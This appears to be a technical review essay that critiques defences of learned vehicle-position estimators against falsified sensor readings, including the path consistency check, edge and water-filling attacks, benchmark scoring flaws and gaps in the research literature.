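Suppose that a recording has 1,000 time steps, including one attack that lasts 100. A "detector" that raises alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps will produce about 45 false alarms and five correct ones. The standard F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

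F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is 0.1 and recall is 0.05, so F1 is 0.07. Point adjustment counts the five correct alarms as 100, which raises F1 to 0.82. Random alarms have a more than 99 per cent chance of hitting a 100-step attack at least once.

According to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), Kim and colleagues showed that random scores beat every leading model under point adjustment on two real benchmarks, WADI and SWaT. SWaT is a water-treatment installation at the same Singapore university. The table gives ordinary F1 scores, in per cent, from *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). Principal component analysis is a century-old linear method that works much like the linear autoencoder in the three-meter example.

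| Method | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Principal component analysis | 34.8 | 32.8 |
| Autoencoder | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| Convolutional network | 41.6 | 28.9 |
| Recurrent network | 41.6 | 29.3 |

All the methods beat guessing, but none does well, and the oldest performs best on WADI. Studies also do not always use the same data. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) cites a finding that some researchers used 127 variables from WADI and others 112, although the dataset is supposed to have 125.

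Some researchers have stopped using point adjustment. *PhaseNet++* (2026) scores its detector on SWaT without it and sets the alarm threshold from normal data alone. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that scores under the newer rules are hard to inflate with a single random attempt, but several can still be inflated by reporting the best of many. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) concludes that the field has no universally accepted standard yet.

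Better scoring would not fix flaws in the tests themselves. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 surveys of industrial intrusion detection and the 83 datasets they cover. Many evaluations randomly split a recording into training and test data. Readings a second apart are nearly identical, so the detector is tested on near-copies of its training data. Another common fault is tuning the alarm threshold on the test data, which a real operator could not do.

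Kampourakis and colleagues found that none of the 18 surveys they audited reported tests on a continuous stream of data, which is how a detector would run in practice. Individual studies may have run such tests, since the audit did not examine the original experiments. Only 15.7 per cent of the datasets came from systems in operation. None explicitly included evidence from the lowest level of a plant, where instruments measure the physical process and where spoofing takes effect.

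*Poster* (2026), a short paper on choosing industrial intrusion detectors, points out that averages over a whole dataset also hide which attacks a detector misses. If nine-tenths of the attack steps in a dataset are unconcealed, a detector can miss every concealed one and still have a recall of 0.9.

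## Checking each sensor against a predicted path

An anomaly detector can establish that a sequence of readings describes a possible journey, but not that the car is making it. Fang and colleagues therefore add a path consistency check, which compares each reading with a learned prediction of the car's true path. The check runs between the detector and the estimator, discarding readings that disagree with the prediction and passing on the rest, so engineers can add it without changing the estimator.

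### The interval test

The method sorts the sensors into groups that measure the same quantity, such as distance along a road. For each group, a trained model predicts what a typical genuine sensor should report now, using readings the check accepted at earlier time steps. Fang and colleagues used a Random Forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The number of accepted readings varies from step to step, but a forest needs a fixed number of inputs, so they trained several forests and switched between them.

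The check then subtracts the prediction from each reading and keeps the reading only if

lower limit ≤ reading − prediction ≤ upper limit

Engineers set the two limits from attack-free training data so that a chosen share β of the differences between readings and predictions lies between them. With β at 99.9 per cent, the test discards about one genuine reading in a thousand. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the prediction is exact, the limits are 3.29σ on either side of the prediction.

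Suppose that σ is 1 metre and the prediction is 1,020 metres. The test keeps a reading of 1,021 metres and discards one of 1,060. It would discard 1,060 even if 40 of the 50 sensors gave that reading, because it compares each sensor with the prediction and not with the other sensors. The test resembles a residual test on a Kalman filter, except that the expected reading comes from training data instead of equations, and a failed test removes one reading instead of raising a general alarm. It also needs little computation, because it takes 50 subtractions per step and doesn't search through groups of sensors.

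### The edge attack

An attacker who knows the limits can put every false reading just inside one of them. Fang and colleagues call this an edge attack. It is the most damaging attack on the interval test at any one time step, because the test would discard any reading further out.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the damage. Assume that the prediction is exact, the estimator takes a plain average, and the attacker sets 40 of the 50 readings to 3.29σ above the truth. The ten genuine errors roughly cancel, so the average is too high by

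(40 × 3.29σ + 10 × 0) / 50 ≈ 2.6σ

Without an attack, the average of 50 readings has a typical error of σ/√50, or 0.14σ. The attack makes the error about 19 times as large. If σ is 1 metre, the estimate is off by 2.6 metres instead of 14 centimetres. That could put a car in the wrong lane, but if the system had only an anomaly detector, an attacker could shift the estimate by kilometres.

The attacker can do slightly more harm by choosing which sensors to falsify. If the false readings will be too high, the attacker does best to replace the lowest genuine readings. The ten genuine readings that remain are then the highest of the 50, and with Gaussian noise they average about 1.4σ above the truth. This requires knowing each sensor's random error at every step, which is far more than knowing how the defence works.

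### Limiting how many readings can agree

Forty readings crowded against one limit look nothing like ordinary noise, and Fang and colleagues use this to catch the edge attack. They divide the range between the limits into 25 narrow bins and count how many readings fall into each. From training data, they learn a cap U(x) for each bin x, chosen so that the count f(x) for genuine readings stays below the cap with probability α:

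Pr(f(x) < U(x)) = α

If a bin holds more readings than its cap allows, the histogram test removes the excess. It hardly matters which readings it removes, since those in a narrow bin are nearly equal.

The table shows approximate caps for 50 sensors, assuming Gaussian noise and an exact prediction, with β at 99.9 per cent and α at about 90 per cent.

| Distance of bin from prediction | Genuine readings expected | Most readings kept |
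|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 1.1σ | 3.0 | 5 |
| 2.1σ | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2.6σ | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3.2σ | 0.04 | 0 |

The outermost bin is nearly always empty when nobody attacks, so the test removes all 40 readings of an edge attack.

An attacker who also knows the caps will spread the false readings out. The best strategy at each step is to fill the space that the genuine readings leave under the caps, starting with the bins where a false reading does the most damage. In the example, the attacker might fit one reading at 2.6σ and two at 2.1σ, but would have to put the rest closer to the truth. Fang and colleagues call this a water-filling attack, because the false readings fill the gap between the histogram and its caps. Each additional compromised sensor does less damage than the one before, until a false reading does no more damage than that sensor's ordinary noise.

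Knowing the worst attack lets a designer calculate the worst error directly instead of trying thousands of attacks to find it. Fang and colleagues regard this as one of their main contributions, and they rightly say that few defences for learned estimators offer anything similar. But they derive the worst attack for only a single time step. An attacker who plans ahead might do less damage at first in order to pull later predictions off course, and the derivation does not show that the water-filling attack is the worst over a whole journey.

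### Results against an attacker who does not know the defence

Fang and colleagues could not find recordings from a connected-vehicle network with enough sensors, so they simulated car paths in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and gave each sensor its own random noise. The noise was either Gaussian or Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and more large errors. Most tests used 50 sensors, and the published tests covered a single coordinate of the car's estimated position over 150 time steps.

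The benchmark is a genie estimate, which requires knowing which sensors were false. In the tests with an uninformed attacker, each attacked sensor followed a different false path, drawn at random from the other simulated routes. With Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁴ and 40 sensors attacked, the interval test alone and the genie estimate both gave a normalised error of 5.03 × 10⁻⁵. They also agreed, to the reported precision, in the other 19 combinations of noise and number of attacked sensors.

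These figures are impressive with four-fifths of the sensors under attack, but the attack was easy to detect. If the simulated distances are in metres, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so the interval would have been only several centimetres wide. A car on another route is usually much further away than that. Fang and colleagues averaged the error over a million runs, but every run used the same true path, so the average is very precise for that path but is weak evidence about others.

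The tests also used maximum-likelihood fusion instead of a learned estimator. This method was given the exact type of noise and used only the current readings. Fang and colleagues chose it to separate the effect of the check from any weakness in the estimator. They report that highly optimised learned fusion does about as well, but do not publish the results. Less optimised versions added some error. The tests do not show what would happen if a few false readings passed the check and entered the memory of a recurrent network.

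### Results against an informed attacker

The next table gives normalised errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, for 50 sensors with Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁴. Here β was 99.9 per cent and α was 90 per cent.

| Attack | Genie estimate | Interval test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Edge, 40 sensors chosen at random | 5.03 | 56.9 | 5.03 |
| Edge, 10 most damaging sensors | 5.93 | 21.0 | 6.65 |
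| Edge, 40 most damaging sensors | 22.1 | 83.4 | 22.1 |

With only the interval test in use, attacking the 40 most damaging sensors raised the error to 8.34 × 10⁻⁴, 37 times the error without an attack. The simplified calculation gave a factor of 19. Part of the difference comes from the choice of sensors. The rest probably comes from errors in the prediction, which widen the interval and let the attacker place readings further out.

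Adding the histogram test reduced the error to 2.21 × 10⁻⁴, matching the genie estimate, which removes every false reading and nothing else. The test raised the error by about 1 per cent when there was no attack. The genie estimate's error here is about four times what it was with 40 sensors chosen at random. The ten remaining sensors all err in the same direction, so even the genie estimate is wrong by about 1.4σ, nearly ten times the normal error.

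If the distances are in metres, all these errors are tiny. The reported figures imply that positions averaged about 3,950 metres, so an error of 8.34 × 10⁻⁴ is about 5 centimetres and one of 2.21 × 10⁻⁴ is about 1.4 centimetres, both too small to matter for a car. But when Fang and colleagues made the noise ten times as large, the errors also grew about tenfold. With satellite receivers whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the same scaling would give errors of about 10 metres with the interval test alone and 3 metres with both tests. The histogram test could therefore make a large difference with ordinary sensors, although nobody has tried the method on them.

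Laplacian noise produces a different pattern because the maximum-likelihood estimate is then the median of the readings instead of their mean. Against an edge attack on the most damaging sensors, the interval test alone gave an error of 2.65 × 10⁻⁴ with 20 sensors attacked and 1.55 × 10⁻³ with 30. The error rose almost sixfold when the attacker gained a majority, as expected of a median. Adding the histogram test reduced the error with 30 attacked sensors to 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, because it removed the excess false readings and so kept the attacker from controlling the median.

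### The price of resisting water-filling

Once the histogram test is in place, an informed attacker can do more damage with the water-filling attack than with the edge attack. To limit that damage, Fang and colleagues had to make both tests much stricter. They lowered β to 80 per cent, so that the interval test discards a fifth of genuine readings, and tried several values of α. The errors below are again in units of 10⁻⁵, with Gaussian noise of variance 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the number of undefended sensors that would be equally accurate without an attack, calculated using the square-root rule for averages.

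| α | No attack | Water-filling, 40 of 50 sensors | Equivalent number of undefended sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.03 | 44.7 | 16 |
| 70% | 4.94 | 26.0 | 10 |
| 60% | 5.24 | 18.6 | 9 |
| 50% | 6.06 | 14.0 | 7 |
| 40% | 7.14 | 9.33 | 5 |

Lowering α from 80 to 40 per cent cuts the error under attack by almost four-fifths. It also raises the error without an attack to 3.2 times the undefended figure of 2.25, so an operator with 50 sensors gets the accuracy of five. Fang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy without an attack as slight, which is fair for the settings they used against the edge attack but not for these. They describe 80 per cent for both α and β as a good compromise, but even that setting loses as much accuracy as removing about 34 of the 50 sensors would.

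The caps limit the damage. At an α of 60 per cent, the error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ whether the attacker controlled 20, 30 or 40 sensors, because 20 were enough to do all the damage the caps allowed. The results with Laplacian noise were similar. With both settings at 60 per cent, the error was 1.73 × 10⁻⁴ with 40 sensors attacked and 6.40 × 10⁻⁵ with none, compared with 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ for an undefended estimator.

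Three of the Gaussian errors under attack are lower than the genie's 2.21 × 10⁻⁴, even though the genie knows exactly which sensors are false. This is because the genie figure comes from the edge attack and the others from water-filling. The genie also has to average all ten genuine readings, which lean 1.4σ to one side. With β at 80 per cent and an exact prediction, the limits are only 1.28σ from the prediction, so the interval test would discard about half of those ten. The defence can therefore have a smaller error than the genie by discarding misleading genuine readings. A fair comparison would run the genie estimate and both sets of settings against the same water-filling attack.

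### Errors that build up

Because the check predicts each reading from the ones it has already accepted, false readings that pass can distort later predictions. Fang and colleagues tested this with the water-filling attack on 40 sensors, always pushing in the same direction. With α at 60 per cent and β at 80 per cent, the error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ over 150 steps and 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ over 70,000. It reached 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ after 300,000 steps.

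The error grows slowly per step, and Fang and colleagues consider this acceptable. But readings in these simulations arrive every millisecond, so 300,000 steps last only five minutes, and the standard run of 150 steps lasts 0.15 seconds. The error also grew at about the same rate between 70,000 and 300,000 steps as it had before. Extrapolating that rate to an hour gives an error nearly 30 times as large as over the first 150 steps. Journeys of an hour are common, and a defence meant for them needs a test of that length.

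### Comparisons with two other methods

Fang and colleagues compared their check with two methods that also learn from data. One is the sparse-attack detector whose error reached 122 when 40 of 50 sensors were attacked. Zhao, Xu and colleagues designed it to find a small number of false sensors (*Data-Driven Attack Detection and Identification for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Sparse Sensor Attacks*, 2023). It locates them using a set of filters and a mathematical shortcut that relies on there being few of them. They demonstrated it on a simulated flight vehicle.

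The other is the reconstruction method of Yan and colleagues, which could tolerate at most 24 false channels out of 50 and assumes that the attacker keeps the same ones throughout. They also have a version for an attacker who changes individual readings instead of taking over whole channels. With 50 sensors, its guarantee covers at most 25 false readings in all the data, and an attack on 40 sensors exceeds that limit in a single step.

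The comparison shows that neither of the other two methods suits the attack that Fang and colleagues assume. It does not show that the path consistency check is better on the attacks those methods were built for, which are probably more common. Ballotta and colleagues justify the usual sparsity assumption by pointing out that sensors are spread over large areas and attackers have limited resources. A more informative test would attack five or ten sensors in a system that satisfies the assumptions of all three methods, and give each method the same earlier genuine readings.

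### How ten sensors can outvote 40

The path consistency check recovers the state when 40 of 50 sensors are false, because it compares each sensor with a predicted path. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no estimator can recover the state if half or more of its sensors may be false, but their proof assumes that the estimator has no reason to trust one sensor more than another.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that when most of the data may be false, an algorithm cannot always find the right answer, but it can often produce a short list that contains it. Suppose that the 50 sensors form five groups of ten, reporting positions of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 metres. Any of the groups could be the genuine one, so the list has five entries. A small amount of verified data is then enough to choose between them, and the amount needed grows only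 with the logarithm of the length of the list. The path consistency check uses the predicted position to make this choice. If the predicted position is 1,001 metres, the estimator uses the first group, even if the other 40 sensors all report 1,100.

The check differs from Charikar and colleagues' method in two important ways. Their method requires the verified data to be genuine, but the check bases its prediction on readings that it has accepted itself. Their method also uses the verified data only to choose from the list, so a rough indication is enough. In the example, a prediction that was wrong by 20 metres would still select the right group. The interval test uses the prediction to decide exactly which readings to keep, so an error not much larger than the sensor noise can make it discard genuine ones.

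A defence might therefore cope better with a poor prediction if it first grouped the readings and then used the prediction to choose a group. The groups would need accurate averages. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms of this type produced only inaccurate lists of candidate averages, and the answers chosen from them with trusted data were also inaccurate.

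Trusted data from an earlier period can also help. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Data*, study an operator who has recorded data but no equations, and who knows that the data from a certain period are genuine. If that period is long enough, the operator can identify the false sensors even if all the other data are compromised. The result applies to linear systems without noise. As in the path consistency check, the operator gets past the usual limit by knowing that an attacker did not control everything all the time.

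### If the start is false

The prediction has to start from some accepted readings. Suppose an attacker already controls 40 of the 50 sensors when the system starts, and the system works out the car's initial position by majority. If those 40 sensors all report a position 100 metres too far along the road, the first prediction will be 100 metres out. At every later step, the interval test will then keep the false readings and discard the ten genuine ones, because the genuine ones disagree with the prediction.

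The error could outlast the attack. If the attacker stopped after a minute, all 50 sensors would report the true position, and the test would discard all 50. The system would need a rule for starting again when too few readings pass. But an attacker who can block or disturb most of the sensors for a moment could then force a restart and falsify the new starting position.

Knowledge that does not come from sensors avoids this problem. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) gives the example of a remotely controlled vehicle that must have been stationary before anyone switched it on. The operator knows its starting speed without measuring it, so the attacker cannot alter that information.

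Chen and colleagues work out how much such knowledge helps when a system is linear and free of noise. An attack on the sensors escapes detection only if the false readings are what the system would have produced from a different starting state that fits everything the operator knows about the real one. If the operator knows only that the vehicle began at rest, an attacker can still add 100 metres to every position, but cannot make the vehicle appear to have started at 5 metres per second. If the operator also knows the starting position, no attack on the sensors alone can escape detection, even one that falsifies all of them.

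That conclusion depends on knowing every command the vehicle receives. If a human is driving, or if the network is only observing another car, the true path soon becomes uncertain, however well the operator knew the starting position. Even so, a designer could make the first prediction much harder to corrupt by starting each journey from a surveyed parking bay or a charging point.

### If every sensor is false

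Fang and colleagues assume that at least one sensor is genuine. If an attacker replaces all 50 readings with readings from a distant path, the interval test discards them all and the estimator receives no data. The operator at least learns that something is wrong, and the car could slow down or stop.

A careful attacker would instead send readings that match the prediction. Anyone who can imitate the predictor can generate 50 readings around the predicted path, spread like ordinary noise, and they will pass both tests. The next prediction is then based on these fake readings, so the estimate follows the path the model predicts for a typical journey, whatever the car does. The attacker can also add a small bias at each step, and no genuine readings remain to correct the estimate.

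### If the car does something unexpected

A wrong prediction affects the check on every genuine sensor at once. If the prediction is 4 centimetres too far ahead, all the genuine readings appear 4 centimetres too low. Random errors, by contrast, differ between sensors, so they rarely cause the interval test to discard many genuine readings at the same step.

If a predicted path is based on a car keeping its speed, but the car brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared, it will be 4t² metres behind its predicted position after braking for t seconds.

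| Time between readings | Distance behind the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.001 seconds | 0.004 millimetres |
| 0.1 seconds | 4 centimetres |
| 1 second | 4 metres |

At the simulated rate of one reading per millisecond, even an emergency stop barely affects the next prediction. At ten readings a second, with the simulated noise of 1 centimetre and limits at 3.29 centimetres, the interval test would discard about three-quarters of the genuine readings at the first step. If 40 false sensors reported the predicted path, they would all pass, along with two or three of the ten genuine ones. The next prediction would still put the car at nearly its old speed, and no genuine reading would be close enough to pass. The attacker would have hidden an emergency stop from the estimator within about two-tenths of a second.

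A better predictor would learn braking patterns from its training data, and the limits would widen to allow for them. But β sets the limits by how often differences occur, so a manoeuvre that accounts for fewer than one difference in a thousand can fall outside them even at 99.9 per cent. Wider limits would also let an attacker make larger changes without being detected. A Random Forest that predicts positions directly averages values from its training data, so it cannot predict a position beyond the range of those data, for example on a road that opened after training.

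Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate predictor because prediction errors can harm the check. They leave out their results on this effect because they consider it intuitive, and they suggest monitoring the predictions as future work. Such a monitor would have to distinguish a car that has braked suddenly from one whose sensor readings are false. In an attack on 40 of 50 sensors, the attacker would supply most of the monitor's evidence.

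## Why the problem has been studied so little

Engineers have published work on sensor attacks for well over a decade, in research on false data in power grids, secure state estimation and industrial anomaly detection. Fang and colleagues built the path consistency check because they thought earlier research had largely neglected the problem. That claim is wrong for sensor attacks in general, but much more defensible for the narrower problem of protecting a learned estimator of a continuous quantity against an attacker who may falsify any number of sensors by any amount.

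### The research that already exists

In 2025, Fang and colleagues wrote that protection against attacks on sensors "has not been adequately addressed". They cite a 2021 editorial, *Sensors Cyber-security*, which is weak evidence for a claim made four years later. Their literature review is more careful. It gives six examples of work on protecting Kalman filters and similar methods, then discusses Byzantine inference, medians, trust scores and anomaly detectors. They reject the first group because it needs a known mathematical model of the sensor data, and the rest because those methods do not suit the attacks assumed in the paper.

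*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a mapping study that sorts and counts papers, found new methods of state estimation in 17 studies, or 14.41 per cent of the total. That implies about 118 studies of cyber-physical security by that date. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) says secure state estimation had interested control engineers for a decade. It also mentions an earlier method that learned the normal range of readings from attack-free data, so training a defence only on clean data was not new in 2025.

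The methods are numerous and varied. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) lists an estimator by Pajic and colleagues that allows for delays and badly synchronised clocks, and one by Keller and colleagues for an attack that switches between a constant bias and an unknown signal. Weimer and colleagues designed an estimator whose mean squared error stays finite however large the false readings are.

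At least three surveys cover false data in power grids. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) cites one from 2020 on detection by machine learning and another from 2023 on the state of the art, and Yan and colleagues cite a third. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) kept 65 papers on anomaly detection after screening for quality and relevance, 18 of which were reviews. Kampourakis and colleagues wrote a review of the surveys on industrial intrusion detection.

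The 17 studies and 65 papers show that researchers have studied false sensor data, but neither total measures how much work exists on learned estimators under attack. The totals also depend on search terms and selection rules, so they cannot be added up or compared.

### What is left over

The problem that Fang and colleagues set themselves combines several conditions. Dropping any one of them brings in existing work.

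| Condition dropped | Example of existing work |
|---|---|
| The estimator is learned | Chen and colleagues showed when an operator who knows the equations can detect an attack on every sensor |
| The attacker may falsify any number of sensors | Yan and colleagues reconstruct a linear system's data from a recording if few enough channels are false |
| The attacker may change a reading by any amount | Nguyen and Raff trained networks to resist small changes |
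| The operator needs the true state | Erba and colleagues, and Ghafouri and colleagues, studied detectors that only raise an alarm |

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have made the problem manageable by limiting the attacker in opposite ways. Control engineers often assume that the attacker can report any value, as in the work of Fawzi and colleagues, but controls a limited number of sensors in a system whose equations are known. Machine-learning researchers study learned models and often assume that the attacker can alter every input, but only slightly. Fang and colleagues limit neither the number of sensors the attacker controls nor the size of the changes.

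*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) goes further than usual for control engineering by allowing for an attacker who knows everything and can make the estimation error as large as they like. When the sensor readings fit more than one state, the paper describes exactly the set of states that could explain them, so a controller can aim to be safe in all of them. However, it still assumes that the system is linear and its equations are known.

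A problem with this many conditions will nearly always have few papers on it, so the shortage does not show that the problem deserves more. Whether it does depends on how realistic the conditions are. An attacker who can tamper with unauthenticated data in transit can realistically change readings by any amount, and learned estimators are becoming more common. Controlling most of the sensors is much harder, but the gap in research exists even without that condition. Falsifying the readings of ten of 50 sensors by 40 metres would already exceed the limits usually placed on attacks in machine-learning research, and most control theory does not cover nonlinear learned estimators.

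### Learned Kalman filters without an attacker

The survey of learned Kalman filters by Shlezinger and colleagues is a good place to test the claim, because it covers the designs most likely to replace conventional estimators in vehicles and drones. It does not consider an attacker at any point. The survey compares designs on six criteria:

- how much the designer must know about the system
- whether an engineer can interpret the calculation
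- whether the filter reports its own uncertainty
- how well it adapts to change
- which kinds of system it suits
- what training data it needs

Resistance to false readings is not on the list.

The five directions they propose for future research do not include it either: systems that change over time, states that depend on the distant past, non-Gaussian noise, filters distributed over several computers, and training that tolerates outliers. The last is the closest, but it deals with accidental stray values that spoil training, not with readings that someone deliberately falsifies once the filter is in service.

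More recent papers have the same gap. The KalmanNet variants described at the start of this reference all treat a sensor reading as the true value plus noise. *Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes seven neural filters, including KalmanNet, by how they compute the gain or the uncertainty. If anyone has published an attack on KalmanNet, it is hard to find.

Kim and colleagues test their filter against large sensor faults, which makes their paper one of the most useful for judging what an attack might do. Their filter keeps the prediction step of an extended Kalman filter. A recurrent network then adjusts the size of the measurement noise and the correlation between errors in the state and errors in the reading. The filter calculates both the gain and the expected spread of the residuals from these adjusted values, so the gain and the spread are always consistent with each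 other. For comparison, they also test a simpler design in which the network adjusts the gain directly.

In the simulation, a small wheeled vehicle measured its distance and direction from three fixed beacons. After the first five steps, each step had a 10 per cent chance of a fault, which added the same error of roughly 15 to 19 degrees to all three directions. Each filter skipped any set of readings whose residuals were too large by a chi-squared test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The table gives results over 1,500 simulated journeys.

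| Filter | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of faults caught | False-alarm rate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural KF | 81% | 94% | 2.5% | 0.210 |
| Extended Kalman filter, tuned | 71% | 84% | 3.8% | 0.223 |
| Network adjusts the gain directly | 52% | 81% | 8.3% | 0.280 |

The filter with the directly adjusted gain did worse than the conventional filter on every measure. It was trained only to estimate accurately on fault-free data, which evidently did not produce residuals that a detector could use. A designer who replaces a conventional filter with a learned one could therefore weaken detection without noticing, because testing accuracy on fault-free data would not reveal the problem.

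Kim and colleagues also prove a limit that would help against an attacker, though they do not present it as a defense. In their filter, a reading can never move the estimate by more than the reading's statistical surprise, with both measured in standard deviations. The chi-squared test's threshold for six measurements is about 16.8, whose square root is 4.1, so a set of readings that passes the test can shift the estimate by at most 4.1 standard deviations of the prediction's uncertainty. An ordinary extended Kalman filter has the same property, but a filter with a freely learned gain may not.

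This limit applies to one step only. The researchers placed the faults at random times and did not design them to escape the test, whereas an attacker could stay just below the threshold and push in the same direction every time. The network also takes past residuals as an input, so a patient attacker might influence how large a deviation the filter accepts later. Adding such an attacker to the simulation would take little extra work.

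Attacks on learned estimators have been studied more outside Kalman filtering. Falas and colleagues attacked a learned estimator for power grids, Imgrund and colleagues attacked a learned weather model, and Nguyen and Raff attacked networks that estimate wear in a ship's engine. Learned filters that track moving objects, the application Fang and colleagues chose as their example, have therefore been studied least.

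### Is regression understudied?

Several papers describe regression as neglected, which is relevant here because an estimator of position or voltage performs regression. The papers differ in the kind of neglect they describe and in how well they support the claim.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, write that attacks on classification are "rather well-understood" in theory and that regression is "relatively understudied". Their bibliography fits this claim about theory, as it lists many results on classifiers and fewer on linear regression, most of the latter from 2020 onwards.

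Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) state in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* that there are "practically no publications" on attacks on regression. The subject may be small, but this claim is overstated, because they summarise ten such publications themselves, including a 2019 paper on attacks on a brain–computer interface and 2020 papers on attacks on time-series forecasts and driving models.

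A third statement, that regression is "far less investigated than classification", concerns the information bottleneck, a method of training networks to keep only the information they need, rather than security. It comes from *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which later tests resistance to attack, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the remark for evidence about attacks.

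All these researchers have a reason to call their subject neglected, since a gap in the literature helps to justify a new paper. Legashev and colleagues make this link explicit when they write that the lack of publications "emphasizes the relevance of this research". Fang and colleagues present their methods as the first to solve the problem. A review, by contrast, is more worthwhile if its subject is prominent, and Ballotta and colleagues, in their review, call secure state estimation "a prominent research direction". The reference lists are better evidence than these descriptions, and they suggest that attacks on regression are a small but active subject.

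### Rare attacks and missing data

The best-documented reason for the lack of research is a shortage of suitable data. Falas and colleagues point out that real attacks on power grids are rare and unsafe to stage. Fang and colleagues had to simulate their traffic because they lacked suitable recordings.

The rarity of attacks cannot fully explain why the problem has been studied so little, because attacks are just as rare in subjects with a large literature. Liu and colleagues used only a grid's equations, with no recorded attack, to show that false readings could pass every residual test on the grid. Researchers can also create attack data by adding a false offset to some of the readings in clean data, and most do.

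A lack of clean recordings is a more serious obstacle for learned estimators. Researchers can prove a theorem about a linear system without data, but to train an estimator for 50 sensors they need recordings from all 50, preferably paired with the true path. Public driving data such as nuScenes come from the sensors on one car. A researcher who wants to study an attack on 40 of 50 sensors must therefore simulate the whole network, and the results will persuade fewer people.

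The newest work is also limited to simulation. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that interprets a detector's alerts, actively gathers more evidence about which sensors are giving false readings, and then recovers the system's state. In tests on CartPole, a simple simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, with extra sensors added, the method did substantially better than existing robust estimators, particularly in long attacks on several sensors. Tests on drones and ground vehicles are left for future work.

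### Theorems that do not carry over

Another explanation is that older defences need a known model, as Fang and colleagues object. Their objection is largely correct, with exceptions for linear systems.

This obstacle explains the shortage of guaranteed defences better than it explains the shortage of experiments, because researchers can feed false readings to a trained filter and measure the error without proving a theorem. KalmanNet and most of its variants still have a residual, so engineers can apply the older tests to that residual, as Kim and colleagues did for faults. The obstacle is real for networks that map readings straight to a state, but it does not account for the lack of attack experiments on hybrid filters.

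### No agreed measure of success

In classification, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. Legashev and colleagues point out that the attacker often doesn't care which wrong label, whereas in regression the attacker tries to push the output as far as possible from the true value. There is no natural threshold for how large that error must be for the attack to count as a success.

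Their experiment illustrates the difficulty. They trained a linear model to predict how much a mobile-phone signal weakens between a base station and its users in a simulated part of Boston. The attack raised the mean squared error by 33 per cent, from 38.5 to 51.4, but the typical error rose from about 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on what the network does with the prediction. They also rejected larger changes because a very large deviation would look like an anomaly, so the size of the attack was partly a matter of choice.

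Theorists do have a standard measure, called adversarial risk. Scetbon and Dohmatob define it as the average of

max (estimate from x + δ − true value)², over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where x is the genuine input and r is the limit on the size of the attack. For a linear model that is exact on genuine inputs, the risk is r² multiplied by the square of the model's sensitivity. Allowing changes that total 400 metres, as in the earlier attack on ten of 50 sensors, gives the plain average a risk of 64 square metres, the square of its 8-metre error.

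This measure does not work for the attacker that Fang and colleagues assume. If r has no limit, the risk is infinite for every linear estimator that uses its readings, so it cannot be used to compare defences. They instead compare each defence with the genie estimate. This works for unlimited attacks, but someone has to decide which attacks to run.

Even with a limit on r, the ranking of methods depends on how researchers measure the size of an attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob studied the common practice of stopping training early. When attack size is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the best stopping point gives a risk no more than 1.69 times the lowest possible. When the measure weights changes to some inputs more heavily than others, early stopping can be arbitrarily far from the best.

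The lack of a common measure may have contributed to the neglect, though no source cited here gives it as a reason. It probably makes results harder to compare and progress harder to see. But control engineers have worked without one for years by asking how large an error an attacker can cause without raising an alarm.

### Newness and the boundaries between fields

Learned estimators are also recent. KalmanNet dates from 2022, and the main weather services began running learned forecasts in 2025. Researchers may not have had time to study attacks on these systems, although this too is an inference from dates.

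Timing is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Shlezinger and colleagues cite work that combined recurrent networks with Kalman filters in 2017, and Majewski and Żugaj cite a learnable extended Kalman filter from 2019. Researchers described attacks on image classifiers in 2013, when deep networks had only recently become good at the task. The nine years since 2017 are a long time by comparison. One difference is that image classifiers soon outperformed the older methods, whereas most learned filters have yet to replace the extended Kalman filter, so their designers have concentrated on accuracy.

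The division of the subject between separate groups of researchers probably matters more. Xiao and colleagues describe research on sensor hardware as "standalone and ad-hoc" and say this has fragmented the understanding of the hardware's weaknesses. This is hard to avoid because there are over 350 categories of sensor, and a method that shakes an accelerometer does nothing to a radar. Most of this work also leaves out the estimator, and researchers have tried very few of the published attacks on vehicles against a system that combines several sensors.

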